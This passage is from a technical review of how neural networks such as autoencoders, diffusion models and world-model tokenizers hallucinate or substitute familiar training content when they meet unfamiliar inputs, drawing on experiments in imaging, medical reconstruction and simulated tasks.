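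All 500 photographs were *attractors*, meaning that repeated passes lead to them from any starting point that is close enough. The test for this uses the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how small changes in the input alter the output. A training image is an attractor if all the eigenvalues of the Jacobian there are smaller than 1 in absolute value, because repeated passes then shrink small deviations in the long run. In the paper's worked example, a small network trained on one image had a largest eigenvalue of about 0.263. A small deviation would shrink to about a quarter of its size on each pass, and to roughly 0.1 per cent of its original size after five.

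The researchers also started the process from 40,000 photographs outside the training set and 20,000 images of random noise, and found no attractors other than the training photographs. This comes close to the strict version of the substitution claim, since unfamiliar pictures led to particular stored ones. But the paper also includes examples of other networks with attractors that were not training images.

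The result also depends on repeatedly feeding the network's output back into it. In a similar network trained on 2,000 digits, the output of one pass could look like a faithful copy of a new image, but further passes ended at a training digit. A perception system that runs its autoencoder once per frame might therefore show little sign of the stored images. However, an earlier paper, *Memorization in Overparameterized Autoencoders* (2018), reported a stronger effect in which the network mapped arbitrary images directly to a training example, called a "superattractor".

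World models, by contrast, often use their own predictions as input for the next step. Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested a simple version of this by training a network on 389 frames of Disney's *Steamboat Willie* to output the next frame. When they started the network from random noise, it replayed the film. Storing sequences also required much smaller networks. One hidden layer of 512 units was enough to store 100 digits as a single sequence, while an autoencoder needed 31 layers of the same width to store 99 of them separately.

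Deeper networks again stored more images. At a width of 512 units, autoencoders with 6, 16 and 31 layers stored 12, 49 and 99 of the 100 digits as attractors. The paper proves that infinitely many weight settings reproduce a training image exactly without making it an attractor, so the training procedure must favour the settings that do make it one. *Associative Memory in Iterated Overparameterized Sigmoid Autoencoders* (Jiang and Pehlevan, 2020) later derived conditions under which attractors arise in infinitely wide networks of sigmoid units, a common type.

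The evidence is mixed on whether the network returns the training example nearest to its input. In a test with six training points in a plane, the network did not always send a starting point to the closest training point in straight-line distance. With the 500 photographs, it recovered damaged originals about as often as a search for the nearest training photograph did. Radhakrishnan and colleagues conjecture that the two methods may be closely related in high dimensions. But similar success rates do not show that both methods return the same photograph when they fail. In two of the failures shown, the network returned a different training image with similar content.

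### Falling back on a constant

A different line of work suggests that networks move towards an average as inputs become less familiar. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, compared predictions with the *optimal constant solution*, the best single answer a network could give without looking at the input. It is the value c that minimises

(loss(c, y₁) + loss(c, y₂) + … + loss(c, yₙ)) / n

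where y₁ to yₙ are the correct training answers. If the loss is the squared error, c is their mean. For an ordinary classifier, it is the set of class frequencies, so a network trained on equal numbers of cats and dogs would give each a probability of 50 per cent.

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets of images and text. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a small model to distinguish it from the training set. The more easily this model could tell them apart, the closer the main network's predictions generally came to the optimal constant. In networks they examined more closely, unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers. The output then depended mostly on the biases, which are fixed numbers that each layer adds regardless of the input, and the combined effect of the biases was close to the optimal constant. The researchers found exceptions,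 including images altered to cause errors, and say they do not yet fully understand when the effect occurs.

The experiments that found reversion to a constant tested classifiers and networks that predict numbers or rewards, not image generators. If an image-rebuilding network trained on squared error behaved in the same way, it would replace the horse and cart with the pixel-by-pixel average of its training streets, a blur that probably contained no recognisable van or pedestrian. The loss of detail would still be dangerous, but a person or a simple filter could notice it more easily than a sharp picture of the wrong scene. These experiments are therefore evidence that networks do not always replace unfamiliar inputs with familiar objects. The 500 stored photographs are evidence that they do not always produce an average either, though that network had fitted its training set almost exactly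 and its output went through many passes.

A designer can also make the constant output useful. In one experiment, Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each possible answer to a ten-class image test: 1 for the correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Guessing a class without looking at the image has an expected reward of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so abstaining is the best default. The network abstained more often as the images became less familiar, while a standard classifier almost never abstained. A generator that must always return a picture has no equivalent default unless its designer adds one.

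### Blends between known patterns

The networks described so far all received an input, but the diffusion models that Aithal and colleagues studied started from noise alone. Their simplest experiment used single numbers as data points. They drew 50,000 training numbers from three bell curves, or Gaussians, centred on 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. Almost all the numbers lay within 0.15 of a centre, leaving wide gaps between the groups. They trained a diffusion model on these numbers and generated 100 million new ones, so that even rare errors would show.

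Some of the generated numbers fell in the gaps between modes, the regions where training data cluster. This is called *mode interpolation*. It became rarer with more training data or more denoising steps. When the researchers moved the third centre from 3 to 4, far fewer numbers fell in the gap between 2 and 4 than in the narrower gap between 1 and 2.

In the next experiment, a model was trained on 100,000 points from 25 Gaussians arranged in a square grid. Its false samples lay between adjacent clusters. When the grid was turned to form a diamond, no false samples appeared along the horizontal lines, where the next cluster was farther away than the nearest clusters on the diagonals.

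The interpolation arises from how the network learns the *score*, the slope of the logarithm of the probability density, which points towards more probable values. In the three-number experiment, the true score jumps from about −189 at 1.49, a strong push down towards 1, to about +189 at 1.51, a strong push up towards 2. A neural network has difficulty learning such an abrupt change and produces a smoother curve with only a weak push near the middle, so a sample can stop between 1 and 2. When Aithal and colleagues replaced the network's score with the true one, no samples showed interpolation.

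Their next dataset had black-and-white images with three columns, one each for a triangle, a square and a pentagon. In the training images, each shape had a 50 per cent chance of appearing and never appeared more than once. About 5 per cent of the generated images contained a repeated shape, such as two squares. Averaging the pixels of two training images would not normally produce a clean second square, so the researchers looked for blending inside the network. In a two-dimensional map of one internal layer, the images with two squares lay between those with a square at the top and those with a square at the bottom. Such maps can distort distances, so this is weaker evidence than the experiment with the true score. Another possible cause, based on Kamb and Ganguli's account of three-legged trousers, is that distant parts of an image develop independently.

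For a more realistic test, the researchers trained a model on 5,000 photographs of hands against a white background. It generated hands with missing or extra fingers, some with as many as eight. The photographs showed hands clearly, so hidden fingers in the training data cannot fully explain the errors. The evidence for interpolation is again indirect, since it rests on the analogy with repeated shapes and on a detector that worked for both shapes and hands.

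These results limit the claim that models replace unfamiliar inputs with familiar objects more than they support it. The models had no input to replace, and their errors were unfamiliar, such as a number near 1.5, an image with two squares, and a hand with seven fingers. The closest parallel to substitution is that the models blended neighbouring patterns. A perception model that blended patterns in the same way might turn the cart into an impossible vehicle rather than a normal van.

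### What later studies changed

Most later papers attribute these errors partly to smooth scores. *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models* (2025) starts from mode interpolation and tries to sharpen the score between modes. In *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026) tested the cause more directly, using three Gaussians centred on 1, 1.5 and 2. They made the learned score smoother by penalising large network weights or reducing the training data. With either change, the model generated more samples in the gaps between the Gaussians.

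They also derived a minimum for the probability that a model gives to a point outside the data:

probability density at the point ≥ C × exp(−Sδ − Lδ²/2)

Here δ is the distance from the nearest dense region of data, C is the lowest density on that region's edge, S is the largest size of the score and L is the fastest rate at which the score can change. A smooth score has a small L, which raises the minimum probability. A model with a sharp score has a lower minimum, but it may not make fewer errors, because the actual probability can be well above the minimum.

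Bhosale and colleagues trained models with a penalty on overly smooth scores. For a model that worked directly on pixels, the share of images with errors fell from 29.5 to 3.0 per cent on a shapes dataset, and from 22.4 to 2.3 per cent on pictures of playing cards. On chessboards it fell only from 71.0 to 56.0 per cent. For photographs of hands, differences in score error accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in hallucination rates. Smoothness seems to matter, but these figures don't rule out other causes.

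Smoothing also has benefits. Chen (2025), in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, shows mathematically how it can place new samples between training examples that lie along a line, and treats this as a source of the models' creativity. Triaridis, Graikos and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance*, argue for sharpening the score only in directions where blends are invalid, since blending two skin tones can give a realistic new hand but blending two finger positions can give one with six fingers.

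Their method uses a classifier to identify the known class that a partly denoised image most resembles, then pushes the image towards that class in the next step. The chosen class can change at every step. This reduced hallucinations by 74 per cent on images meant to contain only one type of shape, by 73 per cent on a version of Aithal and colleagues' mixed shapes, and by 45 per cent on hands. When a model generates images from noise, the user wants them to move towards a known class. In perception, the same push could make substitution worse, so a method that reduces impossible images may produce more images that are plausible but false. For example, if the classifier has no class for a horse and cart, an ambiguous view of one in the lane would be pushed towards "van" or "pedestrian".

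### Detecting blends during denoising

Aithal and colleagues also proposed a detector. At every denoising step, a diffusion model predicts what the finished sample will be. In their experiments these predictions usually settled down for valid samples but kept changing for hallucinated ones. The detector measures the change by the variance

average over the chosen steps of (prediction at that step − mean prediction)²

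and rejects samples with a high value. The paper's headline claim for artificial data is that the detector removes over 95 per cent of hallucinations while keeping 96 per cent of valid samples. Performance was similar across the three artificial datasets but lower on real hands:

| Dataset | Hallucinations removed | Valid samples kept |
|---|---|---|
| Three Gaussians | 95% | 98% |
| Grid of 25 Gaussians | 96% | 95% |
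| Simple shapes | 95% | 95% |
| Hands | 80% | 81% |

The result for hands comes from only 130 images that the researchers labelled themselves. The best steps to examine also differed between datasets. The researchers used the last 15 steps for the three Gaussians and the last 20 for the grid, but a much earlier part of the process for the shapes.

Triaridis and colleagues found the detector far less effective. They searched for good settings and then discarded the 10 per cent of images with the highest variance. This removed 11.6 per cent of hallucinations from the single-type shapes, 17.6 per cent from the mixed shapes and 9.2 per cent from the hands. Discarding the same number of images at random would remove about 10 per cent on average. In the original shapes experiment, where about 5 per cent of images were faulty, the filter caught 95 per cent of the faults, and the reported rates imply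 that it discarded nearly 10 per cent of all images. One possible reason for the gap is that Triaridis and colleagues used 25 denoising steps instead of 1,000, which gives the detector fewer predictions to compare.

Other researchers have nevertheless adopted the measure for much larger models. In *When to Lock Attention*, Zeng, Gao and colleagues (2026) use it in video editing to decide how strongly to preserve the original background. Their system treats high variance as a sign of likely hallucination, but improvements in the edited videos do not show how often high variance actually indicates hallucination.

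Even a reliable variance measure might miss substitution, because variance reveals when a model's predictions have not settled. If the model quickly interpreted an unfamiliar scene as a familiar van, its predictions could be as stable as those for a real van.

Filtering can also reduce errors in models trained on generated images. When Aithal and colleagues repeatedly trained new models on the output of earlier ones, the 25 clusters had almost merged into one by the 20th generation. Removing high-variance samples before each round reduced the build-up of errors. Bhosale and colleagues instead used fixed rules to check generated playing cards, and added only valid ones to the original training set. Over six rounds, the error rate fell from 8.0 to 1.1 per cent. Street scenes can't be checked this way because no such rules exist for them.

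### What small experiments cannot show about large models

The amount of training data can reverse the outcome, as it did for Zhang and colleagues' 20-layer network. The attractor experiments also relied on fitting a few hundred or a few thousand images almost perfectly. A large model trained on millions of varied scenes may never fit individual images that closely, so these experiments cannot show whether it would return an exact training scene. They do show that ordinary training can lead a network to return training images without any instruction to store them.

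Some of the difference between copying and retrieval may come from compression rather than from the number of training images. Zhang and colleagues' networks had enough capacity to copy any image. Hansen and Wang's tokenizer has to compress each frame so heavily that no simple copying rule could work for every possible frame. The autoencoder that stored 500 photographs also had to compress its input, because its layers were only 1,024 units wide and each picture had 4,096 pixels.

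The test inputs also differ from those a vehicle would meet. A shirt is unfamiliar in almost every respect to a network trained on a single 7, whereas the horse and cart occupy one patch of an otherwise ordinary street. A large model might copy the road and buildings correctly and replace only the horse and cart. Experiments with isolated digits or single numbers cannot test for this.

Errors are also harder to count in natural scenes than in toy datasets, which have clear boundaries between valid and invalid outputs. In the toy cases, any number far enough from 1, 2 and 3 is an error by definition, and software can check whether a chess position is legal. Bhosale and colleagues acknowledge that reliable measures for natural images remain an open problem. For a large collection of everyday photographs, they relied, like Triaridis and colleagues, on indirect statistics, such as the share of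 generated images that resemble real ones.

The error rates also vary too much between artificial tasks for any of them to serve as an estimate of how often a driving model would generate a pedestrian who is not there. In Bhosale and colleagues' experiments, the standard pixel-based model made errors in about 5 of every 100,000 samples from three Gaussians and in 71 per cent of chessboards.

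## Image reconstruction tests with deliberately mismatched training data

Researchers can test whether training data cause a model to invent familiar content by changing only the training data. They train one prior on the kind of image they want to recover and another on a different kind. They then take a complete image, calculate the incomplete reading a sensor would have produced, and use each prior to reconstruct the image from that reading. They compare the results with the original. If false ellipses, for example, appear only with a prior trained on ellipses, the sensor and the scene alone cannot explain them.

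Most of these studies score a reconstruction by its peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). A score of 30 decibels means a typical pixel error of about 3 per cent of the brightness range, and 40 decibels means 1 per cent. A reconstruction can score well and still contain a hallucination, so someone has to look at the pictures as well. If a false object covers 1 per cent of the picture with an error of 30 per cent of the brightness range, and the rest is perfect, the score is still above 30 decibels.

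### Ellipses in a walnut

Barbano, Denker and colleagues (2023), in *Steerable Conditional Diffusion for Out-of-Distribution Adaptation in Medical Image Reconstruction*, trained a diffusion model on computer-drawn ellipses of random size and position. They then used it for computed tomography (CT), which calculates a cross-section of an object from X-ray measurements taken at many angles. Given only 60 angles of a real walnut scan, three standard diffusion methods produced an image of a walnut with small ellipses clearly visible in it. The model kept the walnut and filled in detail with familiar shapes, rather than replacing the whole scene with one from its training set, which fits the looser reading of Hansen and Wang's claim.

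The researchers measured how much mismatched training data reduced the quality of reconstructed human CT scans. The table gives the average PSNR, in decibels, for reconstructions from 60 angles with 1 per cent noise. The unadapted results come from a diffusion method called DDS.

| Training images | Test images | Unadapted | Adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal CT | Abdominal CT | 39.55 | 39.73 |
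| Ellipses | Abdominal CT | 30.82 | 33.98 |
| Simulated brain images | Abdominal CT | 29.83 | 34.58 |
| Abdominal CT | Chest CT | 31.20 | 34.21 |
| Ellipses | Chest CT | 31.80 | 33.42 |
| Ellipses | Ellipses | 36.91 | 36.02 |

Training on ellipses instead of abdominal scans lowered reconstruction quality by 8.7 decibels, which corresponds to roughly seven and a half times the squared error. Adaptation about halved that error, but it was still more than three times as large as with training on abdominal scans.

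The adaptation takes place during the reconstruction and needs no further images. At each denoising step the model predicts a clean image x̂, and the program calculates the reading Ax̂ that this image would have given. It then adjusts a small set of extra weights to reduce

‖Ax̂ − y‖²

where y is the actual reading. The extra weights amount to between 0.5 and 2.5 per cent of the network, and the original weights stay fixed. In the walnut, the adapted model recovered the structure well but smoothed away some minor details.

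The chest scan results show that visual similarity between training and test images is an unreliable guide to reconstruction quality. Before adaptation, a model trained on real abdominal scans did no better on chests than a model trained only on ellipses. The choice of algorithm could also reverse the ranking of two priors. On abdominal scans, the ellipse prior outperformed the brain prior by 1 decibel with DDS, but the brain prior was better by 2.5 decibels with RED-diff. No single measure of distance between training and test images could predict both results.

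### How much weight the measurement gets

In *FB-GDM* (September 2026), Séguy and Rodet compared three reconstruction algorithms that used the same prior, a diffusion model trained on celebrity faces. They tested the algorithms on 30 photographs from ImageNet, a general image collection. They blurred each photograph by replacing every pixel with the average of a 9 by 9 pixel square, then added a little noise.

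Of the three methods, Diffusion Posterior Sampling (DPS) put facial features on a cat and turned the roof of a cabin and the textures around it into face-like patterns. The other two, FB-GDM and an earlier method called ΠGDM, kept the cat and the cabin without adding faces.

All three algorithms combine the face model's prediction with the blurred photograph, but they set the balance differently. DPS pulls the picture towards the reading with a strength that the user chooses in advance. The researchers used the value recommended for it. For ΠGDM they used settings that they had tuned on faces by comparing reconstructions with the true images. FB-GDM estimates the balance from each new reading. For a sensor that records every pixel directly, its combined estimate would be

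(b × reading + r × prediction) / (b + r)

where b and r are the weights on the reading and on the model's prediction. Take the two-cell scene (4, 0) and a model that predicts (2, 2). Equal weights give (3, 1). With nine times as much weight on the reading, the result is (3.8, 0.2), and with nine times as much on the prediction it is (2.2, 1.8). The same prior can therefore preserve the single object or nearly duplicate it.

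FB-GDM lowers the weight r as the combined estimate gets farther from the model's prediction, and lowers the weight b as the estimate fits the reading less well. It updates the picture and both weights in turn, 100 times in each denoising step, so a prediction that fits the reading poorly can lose influence. No choice of weights can restore a difference that lies in the sensor's null space.

Giving the measurement too much weight causes a different failure. On faces with a milder blur, ΠGDM at its standard setting scored only 15.28 decibels, even though the researchers had given it the true noise level. It amplified the noise until the noise dominated the picture. With tuned settings, it scored 28.85 decibels.

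So the training data alone do not determine whether a face appears on the cat. The weight may not be the only other relevant difference, since DPS and ΠGDM also use different approximations to calculate the correction. The evidence on unfamiliar photographs is a set of example pictures, with no count of hallucinations and no PSNR across the 30 images.

DPS also produced false faces when the input was familiar. On photographs of celebrities blurred with a 13 by 13 square, it replaced the person's face with somebody else's and scored 19.53 decibels, against 26.76 for FB-GDM. Its recommended setting evidently worked poorly for that blur. Séguy and Rodet did not test faces with the 9 by 9 square, so their results can't separate the effects of an unfamiliar subject and an unsuitable setting. The error was easier to spot with the unfamiliar subject, because a human face is obviously wrong on a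 cat.

### Why smaller pieces transfer better

A prior can also do less damage if it learns small parts of images rather than whole scenes. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Patch-Based Diffusion Models Beat Whole-Image Models for Mismatched Distribution Inverse Problems*, trained one network on complete pictures of ellipses and another on patches of 64 by 64 pixels from such pictures. The patch network also receives each patch's position. Its prior for a complete image is, apart from a scaling factor, a product:

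probability of the image ∝ probability of patch 1 × probability of patch 2 × …

An unfamiliar scene can score well under this prior if its patches resemble those in the training data, just as (4, 0) scored well under a model that handled each cell separately. The program shifts the patch grid by a random amount at each step to avoid seams between patches.

The researchers tested both networks on abdominal CT scans and on photographs of faces, using ten test images for each task. The table gives PSNR in decibels. "Adapted" means the program adjusted the network to each reading, much as Barbano and colleagues did.

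| Task | Whole images | Patches | Whole images, adapted | Patches, adapted | Patches, right training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT, 20 angles | 28.11 | 27.44 | 33.19 | 33.77 | 34.02 |
| CT, 60 angles | 33.10 | 33.97 | 40.47 | 41.45 | 41.70 |
| Deblurring faces | 25.85 | 26.77 | 29.50 | 30.34 | 30.12 |
| Enlarging faces fourfold | 25.65 | 26.12 | 27.07 | 28.10 | 28.49 |

Without adaptation, the patch-based network did better in three of the four comparisons, by about a decibel or less. It did worse on CT with 20 angles, perhaps because so few angles leave the overall layout uncertain and a patch prior contains little information about layout. A diffusion model trained on the wrong data can be worse than no learned prior. In all four tasks, both unadapted networks did worse than a conventional iterative method built on BM3D, a denoiser that needs no training images.

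Adaptation mattered more than the choice between patches and whole images, but patches kept an advantage in every task. The patch networks seem to have done better partly because they memorised less. Hu and colleagues trained the ellipse-trained networks further on just ten CT scans. After one hour of this training, the whole-image network scored 40.54 decibels on scans from 60 angles, but after four hours it had fallen to 37.67. The patch network peaked at 41.21 and still scored 41.02 after four hours.

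The researchers also let both networks generate CT images from pure noise. The whole-image network produced groups of virtually identical scans from different starting noise, which resembles the memorisation that Dodson and colleagues saw with their smaller training set. The patch network's scans had some unrealistic features but differed from one another. A single scan contains only one example of a complete abdomen but many overlapping examples of tissue and edges.

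Hu and colleagues disagree with Barbano and colleagues about how much of the network to adapt. Barbano and colleagues changed few weights to reduce the risk that the model would fit noise in the measurement. When Hu and colleagues tried the same restriction, the patch network's score on CT with 60 angles dropped from 41.45 to about 40.3, and deblurred faces became too smooth. They suggest that a small correction cannot turn a model of ellipses into a model of faces.

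### Tumours that follow the training set

In all these experiments, the algorithm used a formula for the sensor to bring the image closer to the reading. Many image-translation networks, which learn to turn one kind of image into another, have no such step. What they preserve depends on how the developer scores them in training.

A 2018 study of medical image translation by Cohen and colleagues shows that mismatched training data can cause serious errors. They trained networks to convert FLAIR brain scans into T1 scans, two types of magnetic-resonance image that show the same tissue with different contrast. They trained one network for each combination of three training methods and 11 collections of T1 scans, in which the share with tumours ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. They tested the 33 networks on 300 new scans, about half of which showed tumours.

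The strongest effect came from CycleGAN, a method that learns from two unmatched collections of scans. Its training score rewards output that passes for a real T1 scan, as in a GAN, and from which the original scan can be rebuilt. The network removed tumours from scans when the T1 collection contained none, and added them to scans of healthy brains when the collection contained only tumour scans. Between these extremes, a separate classifier labelled more of the translated scans as showing a tumour as the share of tumour scans in the collection rose. The classifier was right about only 80 per cent of real test scans, so the trend is more reliable than any single count.

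Every input was a complete scan, so blur and missing measurements cannot explain this result. Tumours were also familiar as inputs, because half of the FLAIR scans in CycleGAN's training contained them. Their frequency varied only among the T1 scans that the output had to resemble, where they were absent, rare or common. This is evidence that a pattern's frequency in the training data, rather than its nearness to the input, causes it to appear falsely.

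Requiring that the original image can be rebuilt from the output doesn't guarantee that the output is truthful. *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021), a review of cancer imaging, explains that a CycleGAN generator can learn to hide features of the source image in its output. The return translation can then recover a tumour that is not visible in that output.

Training on matched pairs of FLAIR and T1 scans reduced the problem. The most consistent networks were trained to minimise the pixel difference from the true T1 scan, with no reward for producing images that resembled a collection of scans. They clearly failed when the test scan had a tumour and the training set contained none, which made the tumour an unfamiliar input. They could translate healthy scans even after training only on tumour scans. Cohen and colleagues attribute this to the healthy tissue that surrounds every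 tumour, an explanation that fits the later success of patches.

These networks are from an older generation, and the researchers call their example a caricature. But the example is still relevant to any model whose training rewards realistic output more than agreement with the input. For such models, the 2021 review suggests an extra penalty for errors in regions that doctors have marked, such as tumours.

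### A brain model that can reconstruct a knee

The best-known counter-evidence also comes from medicine. In *Robust Compressed Sensing MRI with Deep Generative Priors*, Jalal, Arvinte and colleagues (2021) trained a score-based model, a close relative of a diffusion model, on 14,539 slices of brain scans. They then used it to reconstruct knee and abdomen scans after removing some of the measurements by computer. In one knee scan with a quarter of the usual measurements, the model recovered a torn meniscus, a knee cartilage injury that does not appear in brain scans.

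Their method draws an image at random from those that are probable given both the prior and the reading. Repeating this 48 times also showed where the reconstructions varied. They agreed closely at the tear, so the reading had determined that detail despite the brain prior. In a preliminary blind assessment, two radiologists and a neuroimaging researcher ranked the method best for knees and tied with the competing methods for abdomens and brains.

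The result is evidence against the claim that unfamiliar content always turns into familiar content, but it does not show that the mismatch was harmless. Jalal and colleagues compared only methods trained or tuned on brain scans, so the comparison does not show how much better a prior trained on knees would have done. An older wavelet method with no learned prior also performed well on abdomens, which suggests that the measurements already contained much of the information needed to reconstruct the image.

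Barbano and colleagues later tested the same change from brains to knees, also with a quarter of the measurements, and did see hallucinations with DDS. Their adaptation removed the hallucinations. The two groups used different algorithms and different selections of brain scans, and either difference could explain why their results disagree.

Jalal and colleagues also offer a proof of why a badly matched prior can work. Suppose that the prior gives only a tiny share of its probability to images like the true one. The number of extra measurements needed to overcome this grows with

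log(1 / share)

Cutting the share from one in a thousand to one in a million therefore only doubles the extra term. But the share cannot be zero, and the proof assumes a kind of random measurement that magnetic-resonance scanners do not take. The researchers give a counterexample for the scanner's type of measurement, in which the reading usually contains no information that could correct the prior.

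### What separates the successes from the failures

In *Weak Diffusion Priors Can Still Achieve Strong Inverse-Problem Performance*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested a larger mismatch by using a model trained on bedrooms to recover faces. They hid a large fraction of a photograph's pixels, added noise to the rest, and searched for starting noise that would make the model's output fit the visible pixels. Bora and colleagues used a similar search, but a diffusion model's starting noise normally has as many values as the picture, so the model can produce a much wider range of images. Early in the search, the output looked like a bedroom, with straight edges and boxes. These features faded as the search continued, and the final image was an accurate face.

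The same approach failed when the hidden pixels formed one large block, or when the researchers tried to enlarge a very small image. In those tests, the mismatched models could produce structures that didn't fit the rest of the picture. The distribution of visible pixels therefore matters as well as their number. When the gaps are scattered, every missing pixel has visible neighbours, and neighbouring pixels are related in similar ways in bedrooms and faces. Jia and colleagues measured how the correlation between pixels falls with distance and found nearly identical curves for matched and mismatched models of natural images. But a large block has no visible pixels inside it to which a model could apply this local knowledge.

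They describe the competition between prior and measurement with a simplified model in which the prior is a collection of M candidate images, each surrounded by a small cloud of variations. The probability of choosing a candidate other than the one that fits the reading best is at most

C × M × exp(−δm)

Here m is the number of measured values, δ is the gap in fit per measured value between the best and second-best candidates, and C limits how much more common one candidate can be than another. With M = 1,000, C = 100 and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 4.5 for 1,000 measurements, which is too large to guarantee anything, and about one in a hundred million for 3,000. The advantage of a common van over a rare cart therefore shrinks very quickly as the number of measurements grows.

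The cart has to be among the candidates, though. In this model, the bedroom and face priors contain the same candidates and differ only in how common each one is.

Hu and colleagues found the same dependence on measurement in CT tests with real networks. They compared adapted patch models trained on ellipses, on a different collection of CT scans, and on scans from the same collection as the test images. With 20 angles, the ellipse model scored 3.1 decibels lower than the model trained on the matching collection, and the gap shrank to 0.9 decibels with 60 angles. The model trained on the other CT collection scored 0.5 decibels lower than the matching model with 20 angles and about the same with 60.

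A sharp daylight photograph of the horse and cart contains a lot of information about them, so a reconstruction method that gives the photograph proper weight should keep both. If a parked lorry hid the horse, the task would be closer to filling in a large missing block, and a model trained on traffic could much more easily produce a pedestrian who isn't there.

### Where the methods stand in 2026

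Few researchers now treat a pretrained prior as fixed. *When the Prior Is Wrong* (2026) reviews ways to loosen it. One is to mix a strong prior with a weaker, more permissive one, an idea from classical statistics. Others adapt the network to a single measurement, as Barbano and colleagues did, use patches, or combine the two. Robust prior updates are another option and change the denoising step itself. Jia and colleagues advise using mismatched models when the measurements are informative and no better model exists, and keeping well-matched models for tasks with little data.

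It is less clear whether adaptation is safe to use every time. Hu and colleagues found that it improved every CT test image, even when the training data matched the test images, and concluded that users need not know how severe the mismatch is. But in Barbano and colleagues' tests, adaptation lowered the score by 0.9 decibels when a model trained on ellipses reconstructed ellipses. They also warn that adaptation may fail when the reading contains too little information, because it corrects the model using only the reading.

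Speed is another obstacle to using these methods for perception. On the researchers' graphics cards, one image took about 6 seconds with DDS, 48 seconds with Barbano and colleagues' adaptation and 165 seconds with FB-GDM. All of these methods also need a formula for how the sensor turns a scene into a reading, which they use to check their image against the data repeatedly, whereas a network that encodes and decodes each camera frame once makes no such check.

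## World model experiments: unseen scenes redrawn as familiar ones

The tokenizer in Hansen and Wang's world model makes no such check either. Their study gives strong evidence that it fails on unfamiliar scenes, but much less evidence about what it draws instead.

### The model and its data

The model has about 350 million parameters and largely follows an earlier design called Dreamer 4. It predicts each new frame in three operations:

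1. The encoder cuts the current frame into 256 patches and condenses them into 64 codes of 64 numbers each.
2. The dynamics model takes the codes of recent frames and the agent's next action. Starting from noise, it works out the codes of the next frame in a few denoising steps.
3. The decoder draws a picture from those codes.

Hansen and Wang trained the tokenizer first and kept it fixed while they trained the dynamics model. The dynamics model receives the tokenizer's codes rather than the frame, so if the encoder gets a wall wrong, the prediction starts with that error. To predict further ahead, the dynamics model takes its own predicted codes as input, as though they had come from a camera.

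The researchers' dataset, MMBench2, holds 427 hours of simulated video from 210 tasks, including robot arms, walking figures, navigation and arcade games. They trained on 200 tasks and held back ten designed for the study. All ten came from families of tasks that also appear in the training set, so their graphics were probably familiar in style. The recordings mix expert play, random actions, deliberately disturbed actions and human play. Because each recording includes the agent's actions and the simulators are available, a researcher can compare any prediction with what would really have happened.

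The training set has about 20 million frames, but it's less varied than you'd expect from its size. In some tasks, such as balancing a pendulum, the picture hardly changes. The 20 tasks with the most frames supply 26 per cent of the total, and the 20 with the fewest supply 0.7 per cent.

### Three kinds of failure

Hansen and Wang link each kind of hallucination to a different stage of the model. In *perceptual hallucination*, the tokenizer's reconstruction already differs from the input frame before the model predicts anything.

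In *action-marginalised hallucination*, the dynamics model largely ignores the agent's actions and predicts a future that would be plausible whatever the agent did. To find such cases, the researchers swap actions between recordings and divide the prediction error with the wrong actions by the error with the right ones. They count the actions as ignored if this ratio is 1.1 or less, meaning that the wrong actions raise the error by at most 10%.

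*Scene-diverging hallucination* appears over longer predictions, when physically implausible things start to happen. One example is the arcade game Pong, in which the ball jumps back into play after a player scores. A prediction counts as divergent if it matches the real frames no better than repeating the last known frame would. The *rollout score* is the prediction's PSNR minus that of the repeated frame, so it is negative when the model does worse.

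The Pong error might be a form of substitution, since Pong usually shows a ball in play. But the measures for ignored actions and divergence record only how wrong the prediction is, not whether it resembles anything in the training data.

### From wrong walls to a wrong plan

In the paper's example of perceptual hallucination, the world model redraws an unseen maze with the walls of a training maze but puts the agent and the goal in the right places.

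This mixture may have arisen because the agent and goal would have appeared in many positions during training, while the number of wall layouts was limited. A code that recorded exact positions but only identified which known maze was present would have worked well for every training frame, but it could not describe a new maze. Hansen and Wang did not test this explanation.

The error matters because a planner uses the model's predictions to choose actions. The planner considers 32 candidate sequences of actions at a time, each 32 steps long, and the model predicts each sequence's outcome and reward. The planner then draws new candidates similar to the best ones. After three rounds, the agent carries out the first 16 steps of the chosen plan.

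If the reconstructed maze has a gap where the real one has a wall, a route through the gap looks short. The planner is likely to choose it, and the agent then runs into the wall. Planning again from a new frame may not help, because that frame passes through the same tokenizer. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation*, a 2026 survey, warns of a related problem: a planner searches for whatever scores well in the model, even if it does so only because the model is wrong. The planner will therefore seek out a false gap, which makes it more dangerous than a false wall.

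### Broader training can lead to copying

Hansen and Wang compared their tokenizer with four ready-made ones whose training sets were several orders of magnitude larger. The table gives the PSNR of the reconstructions in decibels. "Seen" and "unseen" refer to what Hansen and Wang's own model had been trained on before it received any data from the ten new tasks.

| Tokenizer | Numbers per frame | Ten seen tasks | Ten unseen tasks |
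|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen and Wang, original | 4,096 | 38.29 | 17.34 |
| Hansen and Wang, retrained with the new tasks | 4,096 | 39.66 | 38.04 |
| Wan 2.1 | 4,096 | 36.45 | 36.62 |
| SD-VAE | 3,136 | 33.32 | 32.39 |
| Cosmos | 2,048 | 32.80 | 32.72 |
| DC-AE | 2,048 | 31.49 | 32.15 |

The original tokenizer's score fell by almost 21 decibels on the unseen tasks, from 38.29 to 17.34. Its typical pixel error rose from about 1.2 per cent of the brightness range to about 14 per cent. Wan 2.1, a tokenizer from a video generator, had an error of about 1.5 per cent on both sets of tasks. A broadly trained tokenizer can therefore reproduce unfamiliar scenes instead of redrawing them as something else.

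The ready-made tokenizers may have met similar images, but probably not these exact scenes, because the ten tasks were new.

Compression doesn't explain the difference either. Wan 2.1 uses as many numbers per frame as Hansen and Wang's tokenizer, and Cosmos uses half as many. A code of this length can represent an unfamiliar maze, so the problem is how Hansen and Wang's tokenizer learned to use its code.

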